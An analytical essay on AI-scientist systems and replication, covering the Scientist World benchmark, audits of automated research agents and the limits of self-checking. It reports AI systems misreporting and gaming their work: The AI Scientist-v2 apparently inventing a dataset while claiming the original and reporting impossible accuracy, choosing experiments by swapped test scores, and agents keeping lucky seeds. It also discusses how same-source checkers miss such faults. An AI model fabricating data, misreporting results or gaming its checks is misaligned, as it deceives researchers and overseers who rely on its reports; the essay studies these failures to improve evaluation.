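*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 machine-learning papers that AI agents have turned into research tasks. Builder agents reproduce each paper's method on a small scale, and other agents then try to improve on it. Under a design rule, the score must measure the quantity the paper is about, such as accuracy, and never the distance from the published number. A checking program enforces this rule by rejecting metric names such as `vs_paper` and `agreement_with`.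 That safeguard is weak, because a metric with a different name could still compute the distance.

An invented example shows why the rule matters. A paper reports 82% accuracy for its method, but a rerun gets 78%. An older method gets 75%. One way to score an agent's replication is to deduct a point for each percentage point between its reported result and 82%. Another is to use the accuracy that an independent grader measures.

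| What the agent does | Reported result | Score for agreement | Score for measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the older method and copies the published number | 82% | 0 | 75 |
| Runs the published method and reports honestly | 78% | −4 | 78 |
| Invents a better method and reports honestly | 90% | −8 | 90 |

The agreement score ranks the three agents in exactly the wrong order. It would also penalize honest people whose results differ from the published ones. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE's analysts precisely reproduced the published result for 77% of papers that shared data and code, but for only 11% of papers whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources.

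Agreement with the published value is a worse target when luck inflated that value. Suppose a paper reports a correlation of 0.25 and the true one is 0.10. A new sample of 100 people has about a 6% chance of giving 0.25 or more. A system that can easily draw 20 such samples has a 73% chance of getting at least one correlation that high. Under a score for agreement, the system would gain by reporting that sample and reproducing the original study's error, much as Anthropic's agents gained by keeping lucky seeds.

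Lu and colleagues apply their rule to the agents that work on the tasks, but only partly to the agents that build them. For 99% of the tasks, the reproduced numbers were within a small margin of the paper's. But the builders scale up their experiments until the paper's result appears. If a claim is false and each run has a 5% chance of seeming to support it, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Papers whose main result never appears don't become tasks, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how much machine-learning research can be reproduced.

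On ten of the tasks, AI models beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they had its code, and in 74% when they started from the problem alone. Lu and colleagues describe the second result as surpassing the human researchers. But the models beat a scaled-down version of the method that agents had built, which may be easier to beat than the original work at full scale.

### What the manuscript leaves out

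An automated check can also read a study instead of rerunning it. Undark (2026) describes an audit in which the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his team gave a classification task to two automated research systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. The team had deliberately corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a perfect method would score 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs. According to Undark, both systems seem to have sometimes made up a dataset and then stated in the paper that they had used the original.

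A reader of the paper can't see that substitution. In the audit that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite, access to the records of the work raised an AI checker's accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%. In another version of the audit, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. Half of the cases in that version were faulty, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The difference was greatest for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. From the manuscript alone, the checker flagged 47% of the projects with a leak and 56% of those without one. With the code and logs as well, it flagged 83% and 22%. The researchers had put many of the faults in by hand and told the checker which kind to look for. The checker was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the records, but it can't recover information that the manuscript omits.

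Shah's team also tested how The AI Scientist-v2 chooses which experiment to take forward. They showed it five candidates, then swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the swap. When a system uses test scores to choose an experiment, those scores are no longer an independent check on its choice.

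Rerunning the experiment on the original data would immediately expose the invented dataset, because the accuracy would be 80% or less. But if the same system did the rerun, it might invent a dataset again and get 100% accuracy both times.

### One system that makes and checks a claim

Replication is informative because the second study's errors are mostly independent of the first's. Suppose half of a system's positive claims are true, and an independent replication confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Suppose also that some of the system's own checks repeat its first result because they use the same faulty code, data or assumptions.

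| Checks that repeat the first result | Claims that replicate | Replicated claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 94% |
| Half | 71% | 63% |
| Nine in ten | 94% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

The replication rate more than doubles as the checks become less informative. In the last row, a replicated claim is no more likely to be true than an unchecked one. A developer who watched only the rate would think the system was becoming more reliable.

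*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how a consistent error can pass a check. Dong, an independent researcher, tested a self-built system that combines programmed checks with a language model from a different vendor than the model that wrote the work. One programmed check traced each number in a report back to the results file and the run log. It flagged all 49 cases in which the report, file and log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. The language model flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly identified the fault in 21.

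A checker may do worse when it comes from the same source as the maker. In another of Dong's experiments, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote scientific code. A model from another vendor flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones over eight readings. Haiku flagged only 26% of the defective programs and 18% of the correct ones, so it could hardly tell its own correct programs from its defective ones. The two checkers used different sampling settings and may differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the same source.

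In Dong's results on ordinary code, a stronger model from the writer's own vendor caught fewer defects than the other vendor's model when only objections serious enough to block the code counted. When any objection counted, it caught more defects (59% against 35%) but also objected to more of the correct programs (34% against 19%). Part of the gap between the two vendors' models therefore comes from how readily they block code, not from their ability to detect defects.

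Using several models should reduce the errors they share. Lu and colleagues rotate models from four families among their builder agents to avoid blind spots, and they require a final verifier that did not help build the task. Nobody knows how independent this makes the models' errors, and language models can closely resemble one another. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the models' ratings of research ideas agreed with one another much more than with the researchers' ratings.

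### Separate human teams

Human teams share errors too, as with the surveys that keep finding a correlation between books and school results, but their methods also vary widely. In SCORE's robustness tests, only 34% of the independent reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect, though most reached the same conclusion. Several copies of one model might agree more often because they tend to make the same choices, which would make the finding look more robust without giving it more support.

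A scientist can build a reputation by overturning a well-known finding, but a system rewarded for the replication rate of its own claims gains only from confirming them. It could raise that rate by reusing the original data and code, drawing new samples until one agrees with the claim, or making only safe claims.

The type of failure depends on how developers use a system's replication rate, and any classification is an interpretation. If they only use the rate to choose among claims, the failure is closest to extremal Goodhart, because the link between replication and truth holds when separate teams do the checking but breaks under unfamiliar conditions. A false claim may result from chance variation in the data, which an independent replication would expose. If developers train the system to raise its rate, causal failure probably becomes more important, since copying a result raises the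 rate without making the claim any truer. The failure is also adversarial if the system understands the check and pursues a goal its developers don't share.

### Systems trained on replication outcomes

None of the agents described here learned from the outcomes of replications on new data. Faraday came closest, but its reward was a judge's opinion of a repeated experiment. Lu and colleagues used measured results to train an 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. A stronger model carried out those ideas on ten held-out papers, and their median score rose from 41 to 106 during training, on a scale where 0 means no gain over the reproduced method. The training reward measured improvement, not whether a claim held up when someone else tested it.

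These experiments also took place entirely on computers, so they don't show how well an agent would replicate a psychology study, which requires recruiting new participants and deciding which details of the original procedure matter. The engineering may be easier than the scientific work. Falck and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirgis and co-authors in which leading agents were proficient engineers but struggled with many scientific aspects of replication.

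A direct test would need a system that tries to replicate its own claims and a separate team that tests the same claims on new data without knowing the system's results. If the system's replication rate were well above the team's before any training on the rate, shared errors would be the likely cause. If the gap then widened as developers trained the system to raise its rate, that would be evidence of causal failure.
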